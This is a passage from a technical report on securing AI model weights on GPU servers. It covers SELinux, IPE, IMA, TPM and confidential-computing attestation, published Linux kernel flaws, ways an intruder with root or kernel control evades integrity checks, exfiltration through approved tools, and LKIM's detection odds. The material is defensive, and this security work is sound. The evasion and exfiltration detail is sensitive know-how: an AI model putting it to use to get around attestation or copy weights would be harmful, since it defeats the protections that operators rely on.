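SELinux uses little processor time. *Designing Trustworthy Layered Attestations* (Thomas, Schmalz and colleagues, 2026) combines it with TPM-based attestation and reports an overhead of about 1.3%. The paper argues that an attacker can mislead the verifier by manipulating an attestation that covers only a few components, so it builds attestations in layers that report evidence about successive components of the system. Writing the SELinux policy takes more effort, because someone has to find out which files, devices and network connections the inference server needs, and revise the rules when a new version needs others. The rules have to allow everything the server needs to run without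 allowing so much that they no longer protect it.

The verifier also has to know that the policy is in force. *PRA-TLS* deals with this by having IMA measure the SELinux policy files at boot. Its SELinux rules allow only one trusted program to request TPM quotes. That program also hashes the client application's code as it runs, which can reveal changes made after startup. Establishing a connection with all these checks took a median of 1.3 seconds, compared with 2.8 milliseconds for an ordinary encrypted connection. That delay is acceptable when a node requests the key to the weights, but not for every user request.

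An access-control policy can also limit what unapproved code can do. If the weight files have their own SELinux label and only the inference server may read files with that label, a copying tool that evades every load-time check still can't open them, even as root. This does not help if the intruder has hijacked the inference server, because the server must be able to read the weights. The company then has to rely on limits on where the server can send data and how fast.

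## Applying the checks to GPU training and inference nodes

Limits on outgoing data help on any machine that holds model weights, but the usefulness of code checks depends on how often the code changes. An inference node runs the same server program, libraries and drivers until the next release. On a research node, people start new containers, compile programs and edit Python scripts all day, so nobody can list the approved code in advance.

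### Which mechanisms suit which node

| Mechanism | Inference node | Research node |
|---|---|---|
| Secure Boot and measured boot | One unified kernel image | A few approved kernels |
| dm-verity | The whole system, including the server program | The base system only |
| IPE with default `DENY` | Practical if the server generates no machine code | Blocks newly compiled programs |
| IMA appraisal | Settings files outside the image | Host programs and kernel modules, but not users' code |
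| IMA measurement | Any unknown entry raises an alarm | A record for investigations, with too many unknown entries for automatic alarms |

A research node with a well-protected kernel can still run unapproved code on the same machine as the weights. It is safer to keep the weights off such nodes. In its study of securing model weights, RAND (2024) points out that most work doesn't need flexible read access to all the weights. Researchers can often use an interface that runs the model for them but resists copying.

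A large training run may use the same code for weeks, so a company can build that code into a fixed image, as it would for an inference server. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) groups machines by their access to weights rather than by type of work. It puts every system that reads the most sensitive weights directly, including those for training and interpretability research, into an isolated "Weight Enclave" that runs only tested and signed code. Experiments that AI models carry out run outside the enclave. The code requirement would be a heavy burden on researchers, because each script they edited would have to be tested and signed before it could access those weights.

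Some inference servers also need changes before they can run under IPE. According to the Linux kernel documentation, IPE can't verify the small pieces of machine code that versions of the libffi library before 3.4.2 write into memory. Python programs use libffi to call compiled C functions, so a trial in permissive mode should include realistic requests.

### An inference node from power-on to the weights

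This example uses a physical server that the company owns. It combines separately documented mechanisms, so the company would have to test them together on its own hardware.

1. The firmware's db contains the company's certificate and the hashes of the boot drivers on the plug-in cards. The firmware starts a signed unified kernel image and records it in the TPM.
2. The kernel reads its command line from that image:

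```
roothash=<64 digits> dm_verity.require_signatures=1
module.sig_enforce=1 lockdown=integrity
intel_iommu=on iommu.passthrough=0
ima_template=ima-sig
```

3. IPE's built-in boot policy lets only programs from the initrd run. One of them mounts the signed dm-verity volume and activates the full IPE policy, which allows programs, modules, firmware and IMA policies only from signed volumes.
4. IMA starts measuring programs, libraries, modules and dm-verity tables, without an exception for tmpfs.
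5. A startup program sets Yama to its strictest level and mounts writable directories with `noexec`. It then loads an SELinux policy that stops every later program from switching IPE to permissive mode.
6. The kernel loads the GPU driver from the signed volume.
7. The node sends the company's verifier a TPM quote with its boot and IMA logs. The verifier checks PCRs 0, 2, 4, 7 and 11 and every IMA entry.
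8. If everything matches, the key service encrypts the weights' key so that only this node can read it. The inference server, which runs under its own account, decrypts the weights from a separate data disk and loads them onto the GPUs.

The third line of the kernel command line turns on an Intel server's IOMMU to confine direct memory access. The image has no package manager, compiler or remote login service, so engineers must diagnose faults from logs or reproduce them on a test machine.

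This node blocks the copying tool wherever the intruder saves it. But the verifier receives no signed evidence from the GPUs, because NVIDIA's attestation for confidential GPUs works together with a confidential VM.

### Signing the GPU driver

A GPU driver consists of kernel modules, libraries that ordinary programs load, and firmware for the GPU itself. Each part needs a different check.

Many Linux servers compile the driver's modules on the machine whenever the kernel changes, then sign them with a local Machine Owner Key. An intruder with root can then use the compiler and signing key on the node. The company should instead build the modules along with the kernel, sign them on the build machine and put them in the dm-verity image. IPE then blocks a flawed older driver that an intruder downloads, even if its signature is valid.

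IPE and IMA can check the libraries like any other files. But NVIDIA doesn't publish the source code of the main libraries for CUDA, its platform for GPU programs, so the company running the nodes has to approve them without being able to read the code.

The host can check the firmware file, but only the GPU can control what its processors run. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez et al., 2025) reconstructs the boot process of NVIDIA's H100 from driver code, patents and intercepted messages. A small controller inside the GPU starts first, from code fixed in the chip. On some boards, a separate security chip also checks the controller's firmware. The host's driver then supplies two more firmware images. The controller verifies NVIDIA's signature on one of them, which then verifies and starts the GPU's main firmware. To run altered firmware, an intruder with root on the host therefore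 needs a flaw in this chain or NVIDIA's signing key.

### What the host's checks don't see

IMA and IPE work inside the host's kernel. Several other parts of a GPU server run code or move data without asking it:

| Part | Why the host's checks miss it | Other checks |
|---|---|---|
| GPU firmware | It runs on processors inside the GPU | The GPU's own boot checks and its signed report |
| Code compiled for the GPU at run time | The host's kernel treats it as data | Compiling in advance, or signature checks on the GPU |
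| Network and storage devices | They run their own firmware and read memory directly | The IOMMU, encrypted VM memory and device measurements through SPDM |
| BMC | It is a separate computer | Signed firmware, its own attestation and an isolated administration network |

Machine learning frameworks often compile GPU programs at run time for the specific model and hardware. The server copies these programs to the GPU rather than executing them from a file, so IMA doesn't hash them and IPE can't block them. Some of the compilers also build a small library for the host and load it from a cache directory, and IPE will block that library.

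A company can compile all GPU programs when it builds the image and leave out the compiler. The approved server then needs only code the company has seen, but the GPU will still run whatever a hijacked server submits. Thiergart and colleagues want AI accelerators to check a signature on everything they run, down to the individual operations that make up a model.

Even then, a compromised host could run approved operations in an unapproved order to get data out, which the draft calls a composition attack. As a defence, the draft suggests having firmware enforce an approved sequence, as in Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design. Alternatively, the company could merge many operations into a few larger programs and verify that no combination of them leaks data. According to the draft, current commercial accelerators have no protection against composition attacks.

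Direct memory access raises a similar problem. Many clusters use GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card read GPU memory without copying the data into the host's memory. Once a program has set up such a transfer, weights can leave the GPU without any further file access for the host to check. The IOMMU can restrict which memory a device reaches, but the kernel configures it, so this protection depends on an intact kernel. Thiergart and colleagues want the accelerator itself to refuse access to sensitive memory, whatever the host requests.

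### The processor's signed report

On a rented machine, a confidential VM keeps the cloud provider's hypervisor from reading its memory. The processor can also prove to an outsider what it started. With Intel's version, TDX, this works as follows:

1. As the VM starts, the processor's TDX module records a measurement of its initial contents.
2. A program in the VM asks the TDX module for a report and passes it to the quoting enclave, an isolated program on the host.
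3. The quoting enclave signs the report with a key that Intel has certified.
4. The company's verifier checks the signature against Intel's certificates and compares the measurement with an approved value.

AMD's version, SEV-SNP, uses a security processor on the same chip to sign the report.

This launch measurement usually includes only the VM's firmware, according to *Full Trust Alchemist* (Galanou, Lubitz and colleagues, 2025). Measured direct boot adds the kernel, the initrd and the command line, but neither method covers programs that start later. The paper's examples come from Kubernetes, software that distributes containers across a cluster. A Kubernetes administrator can install a service that edits each container's specification before the container starts and adds a second container beside it. This doesn't change the launch measurement, and the owner of the original container may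 never notice.

dm-verity closes part of this gap. If the measured command line contains a root hash, the launch measurement indirectly covers every file on that volume. It still doesn't show which of those programs ran, or whether something ran from other storage.

### What a virtual TPM adds

IMA needs a register that it can extend while the VM runs. Intel TDX offers a few, but the launch measurement in an SEV-SNP report never changes after startup. A virtual TPM provides the usual PCRs, so measured boot, IMA and Keylime can work in a confidential VM much as they do on a physical server.

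However, if the cloud provider runs the virtual TPM on the host, the customer has to trust the provider, which the confidential VM is meant to make unnecessary.

Narayanan, Almási and colleagues (2023), in *Remote attestation of SEV-SNP confidential VMs using e-vTPMs*, moved the virtual TPM into the confidential VM. SEV-SNP divides a VM into four privilege levels. The virtual TPM runs at the highest and the guest's operating system at a lower one, so neither the host nor an intruder with root in the guest can change the PCRs at will. At startup, the virtual TPM creates a new endorsement key (EK) and puts its hash in the processor's report:

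`report = Sign_AMD( launch measurement, H(EK) )`

The verifier first checks the attestation report's AMD signature and its launch measurement, which covers the virtual TPM's code. It can then trust the endorsement key (EK) named in the report, and therefore the TPM's quotes.

This virtual TPM saves nothing between reboots, so an attacker has no stored state to steal or to replace with an older copy. For the same reason, it can't keep a disk key sealed until the next boot. This matters little for an inference node that fetches the key for its weights from a remote service at each start.

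### The GPU's signed report

A confidential VM can use an NVIDIA GPU only if the GPU can prove its own state too. NVIDIA puts a unique secret identity key in each GPU during manufacture. At startup, the GPU combines this secret with measurements of its firmware to create an attestation key, and certifies that key with the identity key. A verifier program inside the VM then takes these steps, according to Gu and colleagues:

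1. It collects the GPU's chain of five certificates. It replaces the root certificate with its own copy, because a compromised driver could have supplied a false one. It also asks an NVIDIA service whether any of the certificates has been revoked.
2. It requests a report and checks the signature. The report contains 64 measurement records and identifies the versions of the driver and firmware.
3. It downloads NVIDIA's Reference Integrity Manifests for those versions, verifies their signatures and compares the approved values with the report.
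4. If all values match, the user can let the GPU start work.

The request also includes a nonce, as for a TPM quote.

The verifier looks up reference values for whichever versions the GPU reports, so an old release with a known flaw can still match its own manifest. The company should therefore also set a minimum version. A data center without an internet connection needs local copies of the manifests and the revocation data.

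The result also depends on the VM, because an intruder who controls it could change the verifier program to always report success. The company should therefore either check the processor's report before trusting any information from the VM about the GPU, or have the GPU's signed report forwarded to the company's own verifier.

### Releasing keys to one program

If the service gives a key to the whole VM, anyone who gains root there can get it. Kubernetes makes this easy for its administrators, who can run programs inside a container with `kubectl exec`. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) warns that administrators can use this command to enter a confidential VM and read sensitive data.

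The system gives decryption keys to an AI application only after checking the application itself. The user first attests the key service, which runs in a protected environment, and gives it a policy. When the VM boots, a module in its kernel collects the reports from the processor and the GPU and sends them to the service. If both reports pass, the service gives the module a signing key. The module then hashes the application, signs the hash and sends it to the service. The service releases the decryption keys to the application only if the hash matches the policy.

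An administrator who enters the VM later doesn't receive the keys. Schambach and colleagues also turn off memory dumps in the guest's kernel so that the administrator can't copy the keys from the application's memory. Like Yama, this protection depends on the kernel, so an administrator who can exploit a kernel flaw may still get around it.

### What the 2025 analysis found

Gu and colleagues also tested whether data stays protected between a confidential VM and its GPU. The data has to cross the PCIe connection through memory that the host can read, so the VM and GPU encrypt it first. Their server had AMD processors with SEV-SNP and eight H100s, but its configuration allowed them to use only one GPU in confidential mode.

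Researchers first read the GPU's whole 16 MB range of control registers from the host, using 4,194,304 reads. In normal mode, 7.94% of the reads returned non-zero values. In confidential mode, only 1,042 did, or 0.02%. NVIDIA doesn't document what most of the registers still exposed in confidential mode do, so outsiders can't tell whether their exposure matters.

The researchers then examined six routes that data can take:

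| Route | What the host could see or change |
|---|---|
| Commands to the GPU's control processor | Unencrypted headers and queue positions, which might let an attacker reorder, repeat or drop commands |
| Memory transfers through that processor | Timing that reveals the size of large transfers |
| Reports of memory faults | A counter that shows when a fault occurs |
| Memory shared between processor and GPU | Some unprotected queue data, although signatures may stop altered commands |
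| Clearing of GPU memory | Readable commands and unprotected completion signals |
| CUDA | Unknown, because NVIDIA's software is closed |

None of these findings demonstrates a theft of weights, and most reveal what the GPU is doing rather than the data it holds. But the weights travel by the CUDA route, which the researchers could not assess. They expect NVIDIA to encrypt this data, but call that reasoned speculation. Whether it does is the study's most important open question for a company that wants to protect weights from its cloud provider. The researchers reported all their findings to NVIDIA.

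### What confidential mode costs

Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured the performance overhead on a newer generation of GPUs. They work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field, so they have an interest in reporting a low overhead, but their method is careful. They used one server with two Intel Xeon 6767P processors and eight B200 GPUs. For each comparison, they ran the same work from the same disks with TDX and the GPUs' confidential mode on or off.

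| Workload | Loss of speed in confidential mode |
|---|---|
| One GPU, Qwen3-8B, standard SGLang server | 34% to 39% |
| One GPU, Qwen2.5-72B, patched SGLang | Median 1.2%, worst case 6.5% |
| Four GPUs, MiniMax-M2.7, answers of 2,048 tokens | 1.5% |
| Eight GPUs, same model and answer length | 2.8% to 3.6% |
| Eight GPUs, same model, answers of 256 tokens | 14.4% |
| Training on eight GPUs, 16-bit numbers | 11% to 13% |

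The GPUs calculate at nearly full speed. Most of the loss on a single GPU comes from communication with the host. Sending one piece of work to the GPU takes 15.7 microseconds in confidential mode instead of 3.45, a difference of about 12. Generating the next token for a batch of requests can take around 185 such submissions:

`185 × 12.25 µs ≈ 2.3 ms per step`

In one test with the vLLM server, a step took 4.5 ms without confidential mode, so this delay increased the step time by 50%. Software can avoid most of the delay by recording a sequence of GPU operations once and submitting it as a unit. The patched SGLang server also reads results back in the background so the GPU doesn't wait.

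Encrypting the links between GPUs adds overhead that software can reduce by sending less data but can't eliminate. The figures are higher for training because the GPUs exchange data constantly.

Confidential mode also makes loading the weights slower, which matters only at startup. In one test, data moved from the host to a GPU at 3.5 GB a second with confidential mode on, compared with 51.6 with it off. Another test reached about 10 with it on. At those speeds, eight GPUs each loading an eighth of a 500 GB model at the same time would take between 6 and 18 seconds instead of about one.

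Schambach and colleagues measured much higher overhead on an H200, the generation before Blackwell. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, throughput overhead fell from 62.8% to 35.0% as the batch grew from 1 to 64 requests. Their own application check added no measurable overhead. The fall with batch size fits Asad and Grunseid's account of a fixed overhead per step, but the two studies used different hardware and server software, so they don't show how much Blackwell itself improved.

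Confidential mode has two restrictions that may matter more than its effect on speed. The first is that GPUDirect RDMA doesn't work in this mode on the tested system, so data for another server has to pass through both hosts' processors. The training figures cover a single server, and a run across thousands of GPUs could slow down far more. A proposed standard, TDISP, would let network cards and GPUs join the protected environment directly, but the tested system doesn't support it yet. The second restriction is that confidential mode disables detailed profiling of GPU programs, since the measurements could leak protected data.

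Asad and Grunseid did not test whether the protection holds or measure how long attestation takes, but their results make cost a weaker reason to avoid confidential inference.

### Attesting a Kubernetes cluster

A cluster needs to act on attestation results without waiting for a person. Thijsman, Sebrechts and colleagues connected Keylime to Kubernetes for this purpose in *Trusting the Cloud-Native Edge* (2024). An administrator first registers each machine's TPM and its approved boot values. When the machine contacts the cluster, a control program creates a certificate and permissions for that machine alone and sends them encrypted. The machine can decrypt them only after it passes attestation. Keylime then keeps checking the machine, and if a check fails, the control program withdraws the permissions.

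In their tests, enrolling a machine took 20.91 seconds on average, including 10.28 seconds for attestation. When they started the machine with an unknown kernel, the system detected it within seven seconds and never delivered the credentials.

The machine was a Dell laptop, standing in for a small computer outside a data center, and the cluster had one other worker. The experiment shows that the connection between Keylime and Kubernetes works, but not how it behaves at scale. Enrollment delays shouldn't be a problem, because machines can enroll in parallel and a GPU server takes minutes to start anyway. Continuous checking is harder. Suppose a company checks 5,000 nodes once a minute:

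```
5,000 / 60      ≈ 83 checks per second
5,000 × 1,440   = 7.2 million checks per day
```

If each verifier can handle 500 nodes, the company needs ten of them, plus spares. If one check in a million fails for a harmless reason, the company gets about seven false alarms a day. A load balancer can send requests away from a suspicious inference node, but removing a node from a training cluster can interrupt a job that uses thousands of GPUs and force it to resume from its last saved state. Operators will be tempted to let a suspicious node finish its work, which gives an intruder more time.

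An unknown program in the log justifies cutting off the node at once, but a sensible policy might respond to a single late answer with a second request. The company would also need to stagger restarts, because if all 5,000 nodes rebooted together and each sent a 1.5 MB IMA log, the verifiers would receive 7.5 GB of logs.

Withdrawing a node's Kubernetes permissions doesn't stop the containers already running on it, so the cluster has to block the node's network traffic as well.

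### Recommendations and public practice

In its 2024 study, RAND calls for strict allowlisting of applications at SL4, especially in sandboxes, and for confidential computing to protect weights in use. At that level, RAND considers software assurances insufficient at critical points and calls for hardware enforcement. The 32 experts RAND interviewed disagreed widely about what SL4 and SL5 require, but overwhelmingly supported confidential computing as the next step. In mid-2024, RAND considered confidential computing not yet ready for production. The 2026 benchmark suggests that speed is no longer the main obstacle for inference on a single server.

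The draft by Thiergart and colleagues goes further for SL5, proposing signed code on accelerators as well as hosts, no connection to outside networks, and a physical limit on how fast data can leave. It also lists gaps in current hardware, such as NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, where memory isolation and code verification depend on the CPU's confidential VM as well as the GPU. The draft is a proposal and doesn't describe anyone's actual servers. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to it, but this doesn't imply endorsement, according to the acknowledgments.

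RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. Its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) argues that companies can now build SL5 facilities for inference with proven technologies. The two positions are compatible because the proposed facilities would have fixed software, limited connections and restricted physical access, constraints that most commercial services would not accept. The 2026 report recommends starting on detailed designs and prototypes, so it isn't evidence that a working facility exists.

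Companies have published less about what they run in production. Anthropic's white paper with Pattern Labs describes a design, not the company's production servers. When Anthropic introduced stronger safeguards in May 2025, it listed binary authorization, which allows only approved programs to run, among its endpoint controls. "Endpoint" usually means a staff computer, and Anthropic didn't say in the announcement whether its inference nodes have the same control.

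Apple has published the most detailed public account of a deployed system, Private Cloud Compute, whose servers process requests from Apple devices. The servers have no remote shell and run only programs on a signed list that can't change while the server is running. Apple publishes the measurements of each software release in a public log, and a user's device encrypts its request only for servers that attest to a logged release. But these servers use Apple's own chips and operating system, not Linux and NVIDIA GPUs, and Apple designed them to protect users' data rather than model weights.

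Azure's confidential inference service, which Microsoft described in 2024, is closer to the example node. It uses confidential VMs with H100 GPUs and records the root hash of the system disk in a virtual TPM. A key service checks this record before it releases the key that decrypts users' prompts. Microsoft first offered the service as a preview for one speech recognition model.

None of these documents states what share of a company's GPU nodes block unapproved programs, which locations its policies exempt or how often its checks fail, so an outsider can't tell from them whether the copying tool would run on a given laboratory's inference nodes.

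## When an attacker has root or controls the kernel

The example node refuses to run the copying tool even for root, but only while its kernel follows the company's rules. People often treat root and kernel control as the same thing. On a default Linux installation they nearly are, because root can load a module that runs as part of the kernel. On a node configured like the example, they are far apart:

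| Action | Root, with an intact kernel | Attacker running code in the kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Run a new program | No, if IPE or IMA signatures cover its location | Yes |
| Run an approved program | Yes | Yes |
| Read the weight files | Yes, unless SELinux denies it | Yes |
| Read the server's memory with a debugger | No, under Yama's strictest setting | Yes |
| Change network settings or stop the attestation agent | Yes, unless SELinux denies it | Yes |
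| Keep new programs out of the IMA log | Only through gaps in the policy | Yes |
| Remove an entry from PCR 10 | No | No |

An attacker in the kernel can bypass signature checks without forging a signature, by changing the few instructions in memory that return "Permission denied" or the settings those instructions depend on. SELinux, Yama and lockdown run in the same memory, so the attacker can disable them along with IMA and IPE.

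### Routes from root to the kernel

| Route | Control | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Load an unsigned module | Compulsory module signatures | A signed module with a flaw |
| Write to kernel memory | Lockdown | A driver that offers another way in |
| Start a different kernel with kexec | Signed kexec images | An old signed kernel |
| Edit the command line and reboot | A signed unified kernel image and a verifier | Any edit, if neither is in place |
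| Load an eBPF program | SELinux and lockdown | A flaw in the kernel's eBPF checks |
| Exploit a kernel flaw | None | Every flaw without a fix |

**Modules.** The kernel's build process can create a signing key for its modules. If a company destroys the private half after the build, nobody can use that key to sign another module. An inference node needs no new modules once the GPU driver is running, so a startup program can then set `kernel.modules_disabled`, which makes the kernel refuse every module, signed or not, until the next reboot. Linux loads some modules only on demand, so the company has to load those in advance.

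**Kernel memory.** Linux has traditionally let root program hardware directly and read and write physical memory through a device file. Lockdown's integrity mode blocks these and similar ways of changing the running kernel, and requires signatures on modules and kexec images. Confidentiality mode also limits reading kernel memory, but it disables profiling tools that engineers use to diagnose slow servers. Root can switch a running node to the stricter mode but can't switch it back. Lockdown covers a list of known interfaces. A GPU driver gives programs a large interface to a device that can access main memory, so an attacker could use a flaw in the driver to bypass lockdown.

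**Kexec** has two system calls for loading a new kernel. The older one takes the kernel from memory without checking a signature, and lockdown blocks it. The newer one takes a file and can check its signature, but an old kernel with a known flaw may pass the check. On nodes that don't need kexec, administrators can set `kernel.kexec_load_disabled`, which lasts until the next reboot.

**Boot settings.** A signed unified kernel image prevents edits to its command line. On a server with GRUB, the company can instead make the machine's attestation key depend on the command line. In *Layered Attestation of a Cross Domain System*, Thomas, Schmalz and colleagues used PCRs 4, 8, 9 and 11 to seal the key that signs a machine's attestation results. PCR 8 covers the command line, so if an intruder edits it and reboots, the machine can't sign its results.

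**eBPF** runs small programs inside the kernel, mostly for monitoring and network filtering. The kernel first checks that each program stays within set limits, but flaws in these checks have let attackers take over the kernel. Even a program within the limits can observe other processes and read some of their memory. eBPF programs don't have to come from executable files, so IMA's and IPE's rules for executables don't cover them. Lockdown's integrity mode stops them from writing to another process's memory, but neither of Lockdown's modes bans eBPF altogether. SELinux can restrict eBPF to the processes that need it.

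### Kernel flaws

No setting closes the last route, and several examples appeared in 2026. CERT/CC's *Linux kernel contains local privilege escalation vulnerability (Copy Fail)* (2026) describes a flaw that became public on April 29 and affects many Linux distributions released since 2017. It lets an ordinary user write four chosen bytes into the kernel's in-memory copy of any file they can read. Linux runs programs from that copy, so the user can become root by altering a program that runs with root privileges. A 732-byte Python script demonstrates the attack.

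Copy Fail gives an intruder root rather than control of the kernel, but it also undermines the checks that should restrain root. It alters a program's in-memory copy and leaves the file on disk unchanged, which CERT/CC warns can bypass file integrity checks. dm-verity and fs-verity check data when the kernel reads it from disk, before the alteration takes place. IPE still accepts the altered program as an approved file on a signed volume. IMA hashes the in-memory copy, so it should detect the change in a program it has not yet measured. If it has already measured the program, it keeps the earlier result because the kernel doesn't register the change as a write. An intruder could therefore run new code inside an approved program without taking over the kernel.

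A similar flaw, Fragnesia, followed within a month. According to Intruder's *CVE-2026-46300* (2026), it also lets an ordinary user change the in-memory copies of read-only files, and exploit code is public.

Attackers can exploit another flaw, CVE-2026-98432, without an account on the machine. It is in the code that sets up network connections, and Cornelißen (2026), in *Claude findet Root-Lücke im Linux-Netzwerkstack*, traces it to Linux 4.4, which is more than ten years old. Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) includes it among five attack chains that an unreleased model built. The exploit let a remote attacker run commands as root on servers with a program listening for multipath TCP, which lets one connection use several network paths. The exploit took 53 minutes in Anthropic's demonstration, according to Cornelißen.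 A failed attempt doesn't crash the server, so the attacker can keep trying.

The kernel's developers rate this flaw 9.8 out of 10, while Red Hat, Amazon, Oracle and SUSE rate it between 5.9 and 8.1, according to The Hacker News' *Linux Kernel TCP Flaw With 9.8 CVSS Score Affects Ubuntu, Red Hat* (2026). Go programs have listened for multipath TCP by default since Go 1.24. Kubernetes runs a Go program on every node, so a node may be exposed even if nobody chose to use the feature. On October 29, two days after Anthropic's post, the official kernel had been fixed, but Ubuntu and Red Hat Enterprise Linux still had no fixed kernel. A company that builds its own kernel could have installed the fix earlier.

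These cases were not unusual. The Hacker News' *CISA Flags Three Linux Kernel Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (2026) reports that in September the US cybersecurity agency added three kernel flaws to its list of those attackers already use. Mascellino's *Linux Flaws Exposed Before Fixes as Root Exploit Goes Public* (2026) reported six more in October, one of which had a working root exploit and no merged fix. gHale's *Linux Kernel Bug Could Elevate Privileges* (2026) describes another route from ordinary user to root, for which Google paid $92,337. News coverage favours serious cases, so these examples don't give a rate, but they suggest that a company should plan for several such flaws a year, some of which will become public before its nodes have the fix. AI tools may raise that number. They contributed to the discovery of Copy Fail and the TCP flaw, and Red Hat describes an Anthropic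 researcher using Claude Code to find a 23-year-old kernel flaw.

A smaller kernel has fewer flaws to exploit. Copy Fail depends on the `algif_aead` module, which an inference node probably doesn't need. A node whose kernel leaves it out isn't vulnerable. Virtual machines also limit the damage. CERT/CC notes that Copy Fail can help an attacker escape from a container but not, by itself, from a virtual machine. This protects neighbouring machines, but not model weights inside the compromised virtual machine.

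Some of the controls slow down repairs. SUSE released live patches for Copy Fail. Live patches fix a kernel without a reboot, but they are kernel modules, so a node that has switched off module loading can't install them. That node needs a new image, new approved measurements and a restart.

### What the verifier sees after a kernel compromise

Suppose the node measures programs but doesn't block them, and its log contains `boot_aggregate` and the inference server. PCR 10 has the value Q2. An intruder then takes over the kernel, using either an exploit program saved on the node or data sent over the network. Here t3 is the hash of the log entry for the exploit program:

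| Step | Exploit in a measured file | Exploit over the network |
|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | PCR 10 = Q2 | PCR 10 = Q2 |
| The exploit starts | PCR 10 = H(Q2 \|\| t3) = Q3 | PCR 10 = Q2 |
| The intruder turns off measurement | Q3 | Q2 |
| The copying tool runs | Q3 | Q2 |
| The TPM signs a new quote | Q3, with the right nonce | Q2, with the right nonce |
| The verifier replays the log | Finds an unknown program, or a mismatch if the entry is missing | Finds only approved programs |

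In the first case, the intruder controls the whole kernel but can't restore Q2, so they can only stop the node from answering or reboot it. In the second case, the log contains nothing they need to hide, because the altered kernel doesn't record the copying tool. The quote comes from the real TPM, the log matches it, and every entry is on the approved list.

A log that keeps growing normally is also weak evidence that the host hasn't been compromised. According to Keylime's documentation, the TPM doesn't authenticate the component that sends it an entry, so a verifier can't distinguish an attacker's additions from IMA's own. A compromised kernel can record the hash of an approved program while running a different one. According to the documentation, false additions don't interfere with detecting changed files, because IMA always records a file when a process accesses it, but this is true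 only while the kernel is intact.

Even an exploit stored in a file may go undetected if the IMA policy skips its location, the verifier ignores its path, or the intruder passes it as a script to an approved interpreter.

IPE enforcement makes the first case rarer by refusing to run exploit programs from unapproved storage. So the kernel compromises that still succeed on a well-configured node are mostly ones that attestation misses.

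A reboot can remove an intruder who exists only in memory, because the firmware then starts and measures the kernel again. A compromised kernel can't fake a reboot, because each quote includes the TPM's own record of resets. A company could restart its nodes on a schedule and withhold the key to the weights from any node that hasn't restarted on time. The intruder can return through the same flaw if the new image doesn't fix it, and a restart doesn't remove malicious code from the firmware.

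### Taking the weights with approved programs

An intruder with root can often use approved programs instead of the copying tool or a kernel exploit. A debugger can read the inference server's memory, a crash handler can save it to disk, and a backup program may already be set up to send files to another machine.

IPE allows all these programs to run if they are on the signed volume, and the hashes IMA records are all approved. The node therefore continues to pass every attestation while the attacker copies the weights off it.

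The first remedy is to remove tools. The company should review what root could do with each program in the image, including the programs the node uses. A shell or a Python interpreter can replace most separate copying tools. The inference server needs the same review because it can read the weights and use the network. If it has a model export function, root may be able to enable it in the settings. Engineers can keep their debugging tools in a separate image that never receives the key to the weights.

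The company can also limit what root may read by using SELinux labels on the weight files and Yama's strictest setting. SELinux should reserve the GPU's device files for the inference server, and crash dumps need a separate restriction. The policy must stop root from changing the files' labels, loading a new policy or turning SELinux off. On a rented machine, a confidential VM keeps out root on the host, but not root inside the VM.

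Both remedies depend on the kernel. A limit on outgoing traffic can survive a kernel compromise if a separate gateway enforces it, and inference needs surprisingly little outgoing data. Suppose a node generates 10,000 tokens a second, at about 4 bytes of text each. That is 40 KB a second, and ten times as much leaves room for formatting and busy periods:

```
500 GB / 400 KB per second = 1,250,000 s, or about 14 days
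```

This protection is weaker in a large cluster. Together, 100 such nodes may send 40 MB a second, so an intruder who controls them all could send a different part of the 500 GB model from each and finish in about three and a half hours. The gateway should therefore also restrict where each node can send data, and allow answers to leave only through the company's own front-end servers. Those servers can then look for responses that don't resemble normal output, although an intruder may disguise the weights as text.

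### Measuring the kernel while it runs

IMA can't measure the kernel's own memory, but other software can. The Linux Kernel Integrity Measurer (LKIM), from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory and the US National Security Agency, compares a running kernel with the file it came from. Pendergrass and McGill (2013), in *LKIM*, describe three phases:

1. The baseline phase works out what the kernel should look like in memory. LKIM can't simply hash the file, because Linux rewrites parts of its own code at startup to suit the processor. It simulates those changes, then hashes the resulting code and records the correct values of important tables.
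2. The measurement phase reads the running kernel's memory. Starting from a few known addresses, LKIM follows pointers from one data structure to the next and builds a graph of them.
3. The appraisal phase tests the graph against rules. For example, each open file's record points to the code that reads the file, and that pointer must lead to the right function.

The baseline comes from the kernel's file, so an intruder can't corrupt it by altering the machine before the first measurement. The method also doesn't need a list of known malware. If an intruder rewrites the code that enforces IMA's decisions, the code's hash changes. If they redirect a function pointer to their own code, the pointer no longer matches the baseline.

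An intruder may not need to make either change. IPE's permissive mode is set by an ordinary value in memory, and LKIM won't detect a change to that value unless someone has written a rule for it. Pendergrass and McGill list what a typical measurement covers: code, function pointers, system call tables and process records, but not the settings of security modules. Kernel experts still had to choose what to measure largely by hand.

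Timing is a harder problem. A measurement typically took three seconds on a desktop computer, and it shows only the kernel's state at that time. An intruder can alter the kernel, do what they came for and restore it before the next check. Suppose the alteration lasts two seconds and LKIM runs at unpredictable times, about once a minute:

```
chance of detection ≈ 2 / 60 ≈ 3%
```

Copying all the weights takes much longer than two seconds, but a copying tool started in those two seconds keeps running after the attacker restores the kernel. The tool would also pass LKIM's usual rule for processes, which requires only that each one descends from the first process on the system. Pendergrass and McGill recommend a fresh measurement before each access decision. On an inference node, that means measuring before the key service releases the weights' key, so the hours of serving afterwards are less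 protected.

Updates cause false alarms if the baseline doesn't change with the kernel. This matters less on a cluster of identical nodes, because the company can generate the baseline when it builds the image. Pendergrass and McGill had begun a pilot on the laboratory's own network, but they report no detection or false-alarm rates, so they provide more evidence for the design than for how well it performs.

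Thomas and colleagues later combined a commercial version of LKIM with TPM-based attestation, on a system that filters messages between two networks. Their software measures the kernel first, then the SELinux policy, the configuration files and the programs, because each result depends on the layers beneath it. It then signs all the results together. The tests included attacks on the kernel's code and configuration, but not on LKIM's own program. The TPM will also let an attacker who compromises the kernel after boot use the signing key, because the compromise leaves PCRs 4, 8, 9 and 11 unchanged.

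### Monitors outside the kernel

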